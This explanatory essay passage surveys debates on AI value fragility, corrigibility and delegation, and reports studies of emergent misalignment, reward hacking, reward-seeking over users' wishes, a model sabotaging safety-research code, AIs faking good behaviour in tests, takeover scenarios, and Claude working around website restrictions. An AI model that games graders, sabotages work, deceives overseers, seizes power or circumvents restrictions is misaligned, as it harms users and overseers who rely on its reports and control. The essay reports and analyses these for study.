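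Forethought argues that there is often no safe option, because each of these choices would be a grave error according to some reasonable moral view. It doesn't say which would be mistakes. The inhabitants might also never notice a mistake. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong.

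To show how these risks could combine, Forethought uses a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, while a future better than 99.9% of others is worth about 0.48. Fewer than one future in sixty reaches half that value, about 0.24.

Suppose society gets each of ten factors 80% right. The future then has about 11% of its full value if we multiply the factors, and 80% if we average them. If we multiply them, society would have to get every factor about 93% right to reach half the full value.

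So this argument also depends on how goods combine. To support the view that they multiply, Forethought gives the example of someone whose life is going very well except for severe depression or chronic pain, and suggests that her well-being may be closer to an ordinary person's than to that of the luckiest people. This is convincing for depression, but an equally fortunate person who is tone-deaf has lost very little, so not every shortcoming lowers well-being this much.

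The result also depends on the assumption that the issues are independent. Suppose society has an 80% chance of getting each issue completely right. If the ten issues are independent, it has about an 11% chance of getting them all right. If the same good judgement settles all ten, that chance could be as high as 80%. A society wise enough to treat conscious software well would probably be wiser than average about other things, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

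### Does value have a ceiling?

Forethought then looks for moral views on which a mostly great future would be easy to reach, and finds few that it considers plausible.

On some views, value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. Forethought estimates that civilisation could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible. If the best uses of resources are also far better than nearly all the others, people could come close to what was possible only by finding one of the best uses and adopting it almost everywhere.

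One could object that value has a ceiling, and that a happy solar system gets us most of the way there. This depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that flattens out is practically a straight line, so for us value is again proportional to resources.

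The ceiling could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. Suppose the total value of good things and the total badness of bad things have separate, equally large limits, and a common-sense utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the limit for good things. If a civilisation around 10^22 stars devotes one part in 10^22 of its resources to something terrible, that adds up to a whole star system of terrible things, which is more than halfway to the limit for badness. The future then falls short of mostly great, however good everything else is.

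Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this problem and makes a mostly great future fairly easy to reach. But if a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced the good things elsewhere, adding one happy solar system would then turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one, which Forethought finds very implausible. Forethought adds that if badness has no limit, people who hold this view may favour extinction, because even a small chance of an extremely bad future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

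The analysis leaves out the view that some outcomes can't be ranked, which Chang takes when she calls two options "on a par". It also relies on intuitions that many people will not share. If value is proportional to resources across all those galaxies, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Forethought admits that this can seem fanatical, and many readers will see it as a reason to reject the view.

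More importantly for delegation, a future can fall far short of the best without being one people would hate. Yudkowsky worried about a future that would be worthless to us, but a common-sense utopia that scores one part in 20 billion is still a wonderful place to live. An AI that led people there would have failed only in comparison with a far better future. People would have good reason to keep looking for something better and to avoid making the arrangement permanent, but little reason to regret having delegated.

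### Reflection and trade

An outcome that would rarely happen by chance becomes more likely if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. The essay considers whether people might similarly reach a mostly great future by coming to agree on what is good or by trading with those who disagree.

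Forethought doubts that enough people would agree. People with very different moral views agree today that health and wealth are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. The agreement may not last once technology lets each group pursue exactly what it values. Two people who set off from the same place will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and what sort of brain produces them most efficiently.

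If there are objective moral truths, reflection might reveal them to everyone. But those truths might seem so alien that people would not want to act on them, or would prefer not to learn them. If there are no such truths, it is hard to see why people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways should all reach the same conclusions. This also counts against Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

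Forethought is more hopeful about trade. A collector who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar can buy most of them with a small share of the world's wealth, because the present owners care less about the coins than he does. Moral disagreements can work the same way. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade could therefore work even if only a small minority had reached the right moral view, provided they had something to trade.

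But this wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks almost all of space should stay untouched, since that person wants to prevent exactly what the minority wants. It also requires that no one has already taken everything. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, estimated in his book *What We Owe the Future* that the future, if humanity survives, would on average have less than 1% of the value it could have. The case for convergence and trade later persuaded him to raise this to nearly 10%, and after further analysis he settled on 5–10%.

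This is a reason to be wary of handing control to a single AI, even one with quite good values. Trade can make up for moral errors only while several parties with different values hold their own resources. If one AI controlled everything, a group that noticed a mistake would have nothing to offer in exchange for correcting it. A handover would be much less vulnerable to this problem if large shares of resources stayed under separate control.

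### The same argument applied to people

If small errors in values do so much harm, we should worry about human rulers too. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a version of this worry, in which AI helps some people bring about futures that most others would consider catastrophic. It also gives two replies. The first is that human values might turn out to be similar after long reflection. The second is that the argument applies to anything that gives people more power, so it doesn't show that AI is especially dangerous.

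In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that the usual theoretical reasons for expecting fragility would also apply to slight differences between two people, or between one person at 20 and the same person at 50. If that seems implausible, defenders of fragility need to explain what is different about AI. He acknowledges their answer that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from one another. But this makes fragility a matter of degree, and he says that nobody has worked out the argument rigorously. He also mentions the common intuition that a balance of power makes flawed values less dangerous, though he hasn't seen a very strong explanation of why it would.

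Barnett (2023), in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, asked for the best statement of the case that AI could cause a catastrophe, because he disagreed with much of it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied. In their discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2023, the two made rough estimates of how much value various futures would have, which can be used to compare a future run by AI with one run by people.

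| Who estimated | Future | Share of the value | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Humanity turns the universe over to aliens | 50–90% | Human control |
| Greenblatt | AIs seize power | 10–30% | Human control |
| Barnett | Unaligned AI, built at once | 15% | Aligned AI, built at once |
| Barnett | Unaligned AI, built in 100 years | 25% | Aligned AI, built at once |
| Barnett | Aligned AI, built in 100 years | 50% | Aligned AI, built at once |

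Barnett thought it bizarre to prefer aliens to AIs, since AIs learn from human data and people will try hard to align them. Greenblatt answered that he was judging only AIs that had already seized power, and that this seizure is strong evidence that their makers had failed to give them good values. He also felt that aliens were in a position more like ours because they had evolved. Barnett's low figure for a long delay comes mostly from his strong concern for the people and communities that exist now, rather than from his views on AI. Most of those people and communities would be gone in a century.

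These are rough estimates. Barnett said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers, and Greenblatt guessed that he had spent about a day on the question. Still, both put the value of an unaligned future well above zero, whereas the strongest version of fragility implies that it would be close to zero. Greenblatt clearly thinks a takeover would be terrible, since it would lose 70–90% of the future's value, but that view doesn't depend on extreme fragility.

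The 10–30% figure does not apply directly to a planned handover, because a society that chose and tested an AI before putting it in charge would presumably do better than one that lost a fight with it. The comparison with human control also does not show how good human control would be. MacAskill estimates that the average future in which humanity survives achieves only 5–10% of what it could.

Greenblatt made another argument that doesn't depend on the percentages. He argued that anyone in control who has time to think should do better by first working out whom to trust than by accepting whatever AI training produces. He would be happy for people to defer eventually to wiser beings, as long as each step was slow and deliberate. His argument counts against a hasty handover but doesn't settle whether people should ever hand over control.

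### An AI that refuses power

Carlsmith's main argument is that an AI with the wrong values may still be safe to use, provided that it does not seize power. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As Carlsmith (2025) reconstructs their reasoning in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training. Such an AI would most like a world that people would find worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligent AI would take over and create that world, because it could.

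Carlsmith is willing to grant that a long-term goal that is even slightly wrong leads to a nearly worthless world if a powerful AI pursues it hard enough, but he denies that a useful AI needs such a goal. He uses Yudkowsky's distinction between a sovereign AI, whose values are so good that people could let it shape the future without ever correcting it, and a corrigible AI, which has imperfect values but still accepts correction and doesn't take over. Carlsmith thinks researchers should aim for something like the corrigible AI, one that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" actions such as resisting shutdown.

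He expects this to tolerate more error because it is closer to recognising something than to maximising it. A program that classifies photographs of cats can use some very odd criteria and still get almost every photograph right, but those criteria would matter much more if we asked it for the most catlike image possible. Similarly, a person who won't lie usually rules out the dishonest options and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action possible.

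Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Carlsmith points out that two honest people might also disagree about strange hypothetical cases, and we would not conclude that one of them is about to deceive us. The AI is safe if schmonesty and honesty agree in the situations it meets, or if its behavior is strange but harmless where they differ. In Carlsmith's picture, a slightly wrong goal for the whole future leaves no such room for error, because the AI would search every possible world for the one that scores highest.

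An AI with some desire for power may still reasonably decide not to try to take over if its chance of success is poor. Its decision also depends on how much it dislikes the means, how much it fears failure, and how satisfied it is with what it can do legitimately. People can limit its opportunities too.

Carlsmith concedes to his critics that an AI with a long-term goal may look for ways around its restrictions, such as a route to power that doesn't involve anything it counts as lying. If its aversion to lying is too weak, it may lie when the stakes are high, and if the aversion is too strong, it may be useless. He also accepts that it might fake good behaviour during tests. A reader of his essay objected that training may produce only a thin layer of rules around a planner that cares about results, and that a clever enough planner would get through it. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous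 to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power, and he hopes people can soon move to a better method.

His argument shows that fragile values don't by themselves make every powerful AI dangerous. The pessimistic case also requires showing that corrigibility is fragile, meaning that a slight error in an AI's reasons for refusing power would probably lead it to seize power. Carlsmith says he hasn't seen such an argument worked out. Yudkowsky has also come to rely less on the claim that values are fragile. In a comment Carlsmith quotes, he explains that the book doesn't rely heavily on it because, with current technology, "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss". He expects AIs to end up much further from human values than a mind that lacks only boredom.

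### Refusing power and being given it

An AI that would never seize power might still accept it if people offered it. Carlsmith's argument applies to an AI working for people who can inspect its results and change its instructions. The AI's own values hardly matter as long as it follows their corrections, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy.

In a handover, the AI would have to settle new questions about what matters, and nobody could overrule it. Its values would need to meet something like the standard for a sovereign AI. Carlsmith thinks this may be much harder to achieve than safe instruction-following, and the main benefits he hopes for don't include an AI that people would happily make "dictator-of-the-universe". He would rather people used safe and very capable AI assistants to help them decide later what kinds of AI, if any, should have that much independence.

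People could try to combine the two by telling an obedient AI to govern. An instruction to carry out this year's budget and step down when asked is still limited delegation, because people keep the power to correct the AI. But telling it to make the country as prosperous as possible over the next fifty years gives it another proxy to maximise. Carlsmith accepts that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results when told to, and he regards keeping such AIs safe as a real problem.

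Carlsmith does think that human-likeness sometimes matters. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), he argues that AIs should do philosophy in something like the way people do, because, according to the summary on his podcast, *Joe Carlsmith Audio*, they will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. An AI booking agent will face few of these questions, but an AI that governed a society would face them all the time, for instance whenever it had to decide which other AIs deserved rights.

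Corrigibility is also risky, even if the AI has no strange motives. An AI that reliably follows instructions gives more power to whoever issues them, and that person's values may be fragile too. A president with an obedient AI in every ministry would no longer depend on officials who might refuse an order. Delegation would stay limited only if other people could overrule the president as well as the AI.

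## 2020–2026: Language models, and the difference between knowing values and acting on them

An AI that follows instructions safely still has to work out what people mean by them. Years before anyone could test this, some researchers argued that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would manage it without special help.

### The nanny with the dopamine drip

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore objected to stories in which an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a drip of pleasure-giving drugs. He thought these stories contradicted themselves because the machine is clever enough to overpower everybody, yet believes that kindness might mean doing something to people violently against their will. We would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this, so he saw no reason to call a machine superintelligent for proposing it.

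He thought the storytellers all assumed the same kind of AI, one that stores its knowledge as separate statements, holds its goal as one more statement, and picks whatever action scores highest. It also never doubts its conclusions, an assumption Loosemore called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The story works only if the nanny replies that it doesn't care when its programmers tell it that its reasoning can go wrong and that the drip is an obvious case. But a clever machine would know that its concepts are vague and that it has to cut its searches short, so it ought to take their objection as evidence of a mistake.

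Yudkowsky had described an AI that must check its plans with its programmers, and that rewires their brains so that they approve. Loosemore found this odd, because an AI that has to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone's brain. He is right if the AI must ask before every action. But Yudkowsky was picturing an AI that tries to maximise the programmers' satisfaction, and rewiring their brains would serve that goal.

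Loosemore expected real AI to work more like a brain, with huge numbers of small elements adjusting to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints at once. Its goals would depend on the same elements as its knowledge, so context could always affect those goals. He noted that there were no human-level machines of the logical kind, while about seven billion people had intelligence of the brain-like kind.

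Kaj Sotala, who had defended the pessimistic view, conceded much of this in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015). He imagined programmers training an AI by asking it to stack blocks, turn off the lights and write a sonnet. For each request, the AI had to use context to guess what they meant. An AI that ignored all context when asked to make people happy would have failed long before, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block.

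Sotala thought that Muehlhauser and Helm had conflated two claims in their genie example. The genie illustrates what he called the Indifference Thesis, that an AI can do harm simply by not caring about something people care about, as builders destroy ants' nests without hating ants. But it doesn't support the Difficulty Thesis, that getting an AI to care about the right things is so hard that even careful engineers may fail. He now defended only a weaker claim, that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most concepts, so an otherwise intelligent AI might end up with different ones. He retreated partly because programs given fairly simple language tasks seemed to learn a great deal about the world as a side effect.

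He suggested three reasons why values might be harder. First, people may rely on inborn empathy that a machine lacks. Sotala had met someone with strong psychopathic traits who believed until rather late in life that crying was a strategy for getting sympathy, yet who was popular and charming. Second, people may behave well mainly because others hold them to account, and a machine that learned this pattern would behave well only while someone could punish it. Third, human values may depend on human needs. A machine that doesn't eat could come to value cows as highly as people much faster than humans, who enjoy eating beef.

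Only the suggestion about empathy concerns knowledge, and Sotala expected a superintelligence to discover the truth eventually. He worried that it would have settled on other values by then. Loosemore predicted the form of general-purpose AI rather well, since today's models are neural networks that are extremely good at using context. But he wrongly assumed that a machine that notices a clash between its plan and its makers' intentions will try to fix the plan. It will if it aims at what they intended. A machine with other aims can understand their intentions and still follow its own coherent plan, just as a con artist can understand exactly what his victim wants.

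### Learning to predict moral judgements

In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released a test called ETHICS in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It contains more than 130,000 short examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and common-sense morality. In one task, the model judges whether what a narrator did was clearly wrong. The best models of the time answered about 90% of the ordinary common-sense questions correctly, but only about two thirds of a harder set. These results are now dated, and researchers soon moved on to comparing models' moral advice with people's.

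In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by human writers, without saying which was which. The participants generally rated GPT-4's evaluations as better. However, the human writers were undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style.

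*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. They rated the two about equally on nuance.

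In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) also asked academics who study ethics, a rabbi and several pastors to judge the advice, because laypeople might miss flaws that a specialist would see. They used twenty of Appiah's columns that appeared after GPT-4's release, and gave GPT-4 one of his replies to show his style. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, ratings of GPT-4's advice and Appiah's differed by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. When raters had to choose between unlabelled answers, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few experts to conclude much from this.

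In a follow-up with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that 72.6% of those who had seen no advice would rather hear from a human expert than an AI. Among people who read answers from both, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were labelled and 46.3% when they were not. Much of the reluctance to take moral advice from an AI therefore seems to disappear once people have read some.

These ratings measure how good the advice seems, and such dilemmas have no answer key. In research described by PsyPost, models favoured inaction even more than people did, and their decisions could change depending on whether the question was worded so that "yes" or "no" meant acting. Maximilian Maier, a psychologist who worked on the research, warned against relying uncritically on advice that merely sounds compelling.

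A model can also rank actions much as people do while misjudging how good or bad they are. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The correlation was high, yet the models' ratings clearly differed from the human average in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts too favourably and bad acts too harshly. A high correlation doesn't rule out such errors, since a judge who gave every crime twice the sentence her colleagues did would still correlate perfectly with them.

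In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think much of the recent pessimism about LLMs' moral reasoning comes from poor tests. They re-examined MoReBench, for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis of each moral dilemma should cover. Leading models' written advice covered only about 70% of the items on these checklists. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write checklists themselves, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, the checklists of three leading models covered between 83.6% and 89% of the philosophers' items. Together, eleven models listed more than twice as many considerations that the philosophers had missed as the philosophers listed that the models had missed.

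This is good evidence that models know which considerations matter. It is weaker evidence of good judgement, because a small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81.2% of the human checklists while its advice scored 54.4%. Listing considerations can't be very hard if such a small model does it nearly as well as the best ones, and the main difficulty in most dilemmas is weighing them. The models in many of these studies are also a generation or more behind those of late 2026. Still, a system that can name nearly everything a philosopher would think of is very different from the genie that didn't know blowing up the house was a bad way to rescue someone.

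### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that people who had worried about specifying values should now worry less, namely Yudkowsky and two colleagues at his Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. He granted that they had never doubted a superintelligence would understand people, but he challenged their claim that it would be hard to obtain an explicit function that rates any outcome roughly as a person would.

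GPT-4 gives sensible answers when people ask it which outcomes are good, and it usually does what they meant. Barnett concluded that designers could soon query a model and treat its answers as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. An AI's private understanding would be useless for this purpose, because the AI might lie about what it knew or keep quiet. If Barnett is right, complexity of value shows only that machines have to learn values, since nobody can program them by hand. He added that having such a function doesn't make an AI care about it.

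In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that human values now have a very short description, because the instruction "ask the model what is good" roughly picks them out. Another answered that "dial a random number and ask whoever picks up" is just as short and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Defenders of Barnett replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system and use all the information the system has.

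The defenders have the stronger argument in that exchange, but Barnett's own proposal has a gap. He suggests that one could, hypothetically, connect such a function to a machine that maximises it. A function that judges ordinary outcomes as well as a person does may still badly misjudge the strange outcomes a powerful maximiser would find. The proposal is safer if the model only judges plans that people are already considering. A hospital could ask it whether an admissions policy would harm the very sick, and it would almost certainly answer yes.

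### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied that he had always distinguished what a machine can predict from what it prefers, and that the complexity of values makes it hard to get them into the machine's preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, since such a machine might well include the bearings but their roughness was never the obstacle to building it.

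Another commenter explained why better knowledge might not help, even though it makes human values easier to point to. Suppose a model needs 20 bits to specify "pursue what people value" and 15 bits to specify "pursue high ratings". If both goals produce the same behaviour in training, and each extra bit makes a goal half as likely to be learned, the ratings goal is 2^5, or 32, times as likely. A more knowledgeable model might need only 12 bits and 7 bits, but the ratio would still be 32. Nobody has measured such lengths, and real training may not favour simplicity in this way. But the example shows that training could produce a model with a different goal even if Barnett's short instruction exists.

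Yudkowsky and Soares restated the worry in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that developers don't get what they train for. Natural selection favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. People can understand why they evolved a taste for sugar without feeling any duty to eat it. Similarly, an AI might understand exactly what its trainers were trying to reward and still want something else.

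The older texts support Barnett on what the institute had claimed. In a passage Barnett quotes, the institute's 2017 research agenda calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The first difficulty Soares named was that Mickey's instructions left out things Mickey cared about. A listener could reasonably have concluded that specifying values was one of the main problems.

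But the same agenda warns that a system clever enough to work out people's goals must also "be deliberately constructed to pursue them". Its example is that people who learn that sex evolved for reproduction don't start to abhor contraceptives. So the institute had already claimed, before GPT-4, that it would be hard both to make a system understand human values and to make it care about them. Its emphasis later moved to the second difficulty, which remained. Yudkowsky goes too far when he says, in his 2024 note on the wish essay, that he would have used an AI as his main example if the essay had been about what AIs can't do. The essay is plainly meant to bear on how to instruct a powerful machine, as he says a few lines later.

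The institute was surprised mainly by the timing. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect such good language ability so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been true, a machine would have understood people only once it was almost too powerful to correct, too late for its understanding to help make it safe. Early language ability considerably changes the argument against delegation, because programmers no longer need to foresee every unstated value. They can write guidance for a model that already knows most of them.

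### Writing values down for a reader who understands

Developers now specify much of what they want in ordinary prose. *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method from Anthropic. A model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles, and these choices are used as the reward for further training. A model therefore interprets the principles that people wrote thousands of times during training.

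In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models. It has more than 20,000 words, over a hundred times the length of the thousand-byte description that Yudkowsky imagined, and most of it explains the reasons behind its guidance. Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing rules, because rules fail to anticipate every situation. It keeps only a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to put supporting human oversight above its other ethical values. Its reason is an old one from the theory of value learning: training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it.

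OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, reads more like a manual. It sets out whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a business using the model and an individual user want different things, and it gives many examples of good and bad replies. Under the spec, the model should be rationally optimistic and keep refusals to about a sentence.

Both documents rely on the model's knowledge of people to work out what "harm" or "preachy" covers in cases the writers never considered. So the old claim that nobody can write human values down in full may be true, but may matter much less than it did. However, the model's interpretation can differ from the writers', and different versions can interpret the same situation differently. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next,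 but could not determine whether anyone had intended the change.

### Do models follow their makers' guidance?

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic audit of whether models follow their developers' guidance. It divided three developers' guidance into 118 statements and used a model to write 20 test prompts for each. Each developer's own model then answered the prompts and judged whether its answers complied. This is a minimum standard that developers should be able to meet, since their own models do the judging.

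| Developer | Guidance | Statements | Test prompts | Answers that complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's constitution of 2023 | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | Model Spec of 2025 | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | Sparrow rules of 2022 | 23 | 460 | 64% |

These are not failure rates for everyday use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The figure for Google is especially hard to interpret, since its researchers wrote the Sparrow rules for an earlier experimental chatbot. Some failures are trivial. For example, Anthropic's models did badly on OpenAI's rule that refusals should be short because they explained themselves at length, which Anthropic had never told them not to do.

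In one case the wording of the guidance was at fault. OpenAI's statement about preventing imminent harm required the model to offer a disclaimer and generic advice. Several models instead explained how to perform CPR (chest compressions and rescue breaths for someone whose heart has stopped). The judging models marked these answers as non-compliant because they broke the letter of the rule, even though they served its purpose. A developer who used those grades as a reward would train its model to be less helpful to a dying person. This is the old problem of proxies, since the reward would track the rule's wording rather than its purpose.

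OpenAI had the opposite problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o more prone to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against such sycophancy. Ahmed and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed how it had weighted different feedback signals in training. A more complete description of good behaviour wouldn't have helped, because the training rewarded something else.

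### Bad behaviour from a model that knows better

*Emergent Misalignment*, published by Jan Betley and colleagues in February 2025, is one of the clearest demonstrations that a model can know about values without acting on them. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model about unrelated topics. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans or giving harmful advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o essentially never did this.

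In the control experiments, training on the same code didn't have this effect when the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. Without that explanation, the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly sabotage a user's program, and to have applied it elsewhere.

This shows weak commitment rather than ignorance, in the sense that a small amount of narrow training was enough to replace good behaviour with bad. A few thousand coding examples can't have erased what GPT-4o had learned about slavery, and a model could hardly produce harmful answers so readily without having learned which ones were harmful.

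Yet Yudkowsky himself called the result possibly the best AI news of the year so far. It suggested to him that training had linked many good things, including good intentions and secure code, so that pushing a model away from one pushed it away from the rest. If pushing a model toward one also pushes it toward the rest, developers might not have to instil hundreds of values separately. The complexity of human values would then matter less for making a system care about them, as well as for making it understand them. The same link would also mean that one mistake could damage many values at once.

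OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a pattern inside the model, which they associated with a toxic character, largely controlled emergent misalignment. They also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a more realistic starting point in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where such cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to behave harmfully in other ways, and it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of test runs.

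Ordinary safety training then made MacDiarmid's model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned on some agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although it still cheated. So the harm depended heavily on how the model interpreted the cheating. Again, the model had learned what people wanted, but training had rewarded it for doing something else.

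In July 2026 Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two motives more directly, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that the grader of its work wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it did. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

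The researchers had told the models what the users or developers wanted, so ignorance can't explain the result. It shows that the prospect of a good grade influenced the models more than people's wishes did, and increasingly so as training went on. Russell hoped that a machine would treat human behaviour as evidence about what people value. A machine that has learned to treat it as evidence about how to score well will look much the same until what scores well differs from what people value.

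Experiments like these are artificial, which is partly why Anthropic's October 9, 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, attracted attention. The company disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

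This pattern isn't clearly a case of either ignorance of values or weak commitment to them. An agent that gets round an obstacle may know that its user would object and carry on regardless. It may also mistake the obstacle for a technical fault, or not realise that a website in a test is real. In those two cases it has misjudged its situation, but it doesn't lack knowledge of values. The report does show that a model with a long and careful constitution can still do things its makers didn't want, outside any experiment designed to make it misbehave.

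### How much the failures count

Barnett's later restatement of his view is the best starting point for optimism. He recalls that around 2015 many people expected a general AI to follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme. He observes that language models usually don't behave like that. A request to make a lot of paperclips will get a suggested supplier or a question about how many you need. The audit supports him to some extent, since two developers' models complied at least three quarters of the time on prompts chosen partly to expose failures. One of the models that Li, Fung and colleagues tested in simulated jobs committed no deliberate violations, so high violation rates aren't inevitable in language models.

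Optimists also have good reasons to doubt that the training experiments predict what happens in deployment. Betley's team trained the model on sabotage, which developers try to avoid. Højmark's team used a run without the safety training that a released model would get, and planted the conflicting beliefs themselves. The remedies have also required surprisingly little effort, with a few hundred examples being enough in one case and a change of instructions in the other. This evidence fits fairly well with Carlsmith's view that an AI can follow instructions safely even if its motives are imperfect.

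There are two reasons not to take too much comfort from this. First, MacDiarmid's model passed conversational tests after safety training but still misbehaved as an agent, so good behaviour in the situations developers check most often is limited evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Second, as models improve, people will find it harder to tell good work from work that only earns a good grade. Barnett expects people to handle this in steps, checking a model slightly smarter than themselves and then using it to help check the next. A critic replied that when researchers tried such a chain with language models, it helped with chess puzzles but not with judging which chatbot answers people would prefer. That was an early attempt with weak models, and it doesn't show that a chain of well-aligned models would fail.

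How much a given failure rate matters depends on what people have delegated. Suppose a model acts as intended in 99.9% of cases. A hospital that uses it for 500 admissions a day can expect a bad decision about every two days, and doctors who review a sample will soon learn what kind of patient it gets wrong. They can then change the guidance, which the model will probably understand. But people would decide only once to put an AI permanently in charge, and they would be relying on a good record it built up while they could still correct it. Sotala's worry about human enforcement applies here. If the AI behaved well partly because someone was grading it, its record is weak evidence of how it would behave when nobody could.

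## 2025–2026: Deciding which decisions to delegate

Defenders of delegation can point out that people often delegate to others with different values. A patient lets a surgeon operate without asking what the surgeon thinks about religion or money, and investors hire advisers who would prefer to charge them more. So someone who won't delegate to an AI because its values are slightly wrong has to explain why delegating to people is different.

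### Contracts always have gaps

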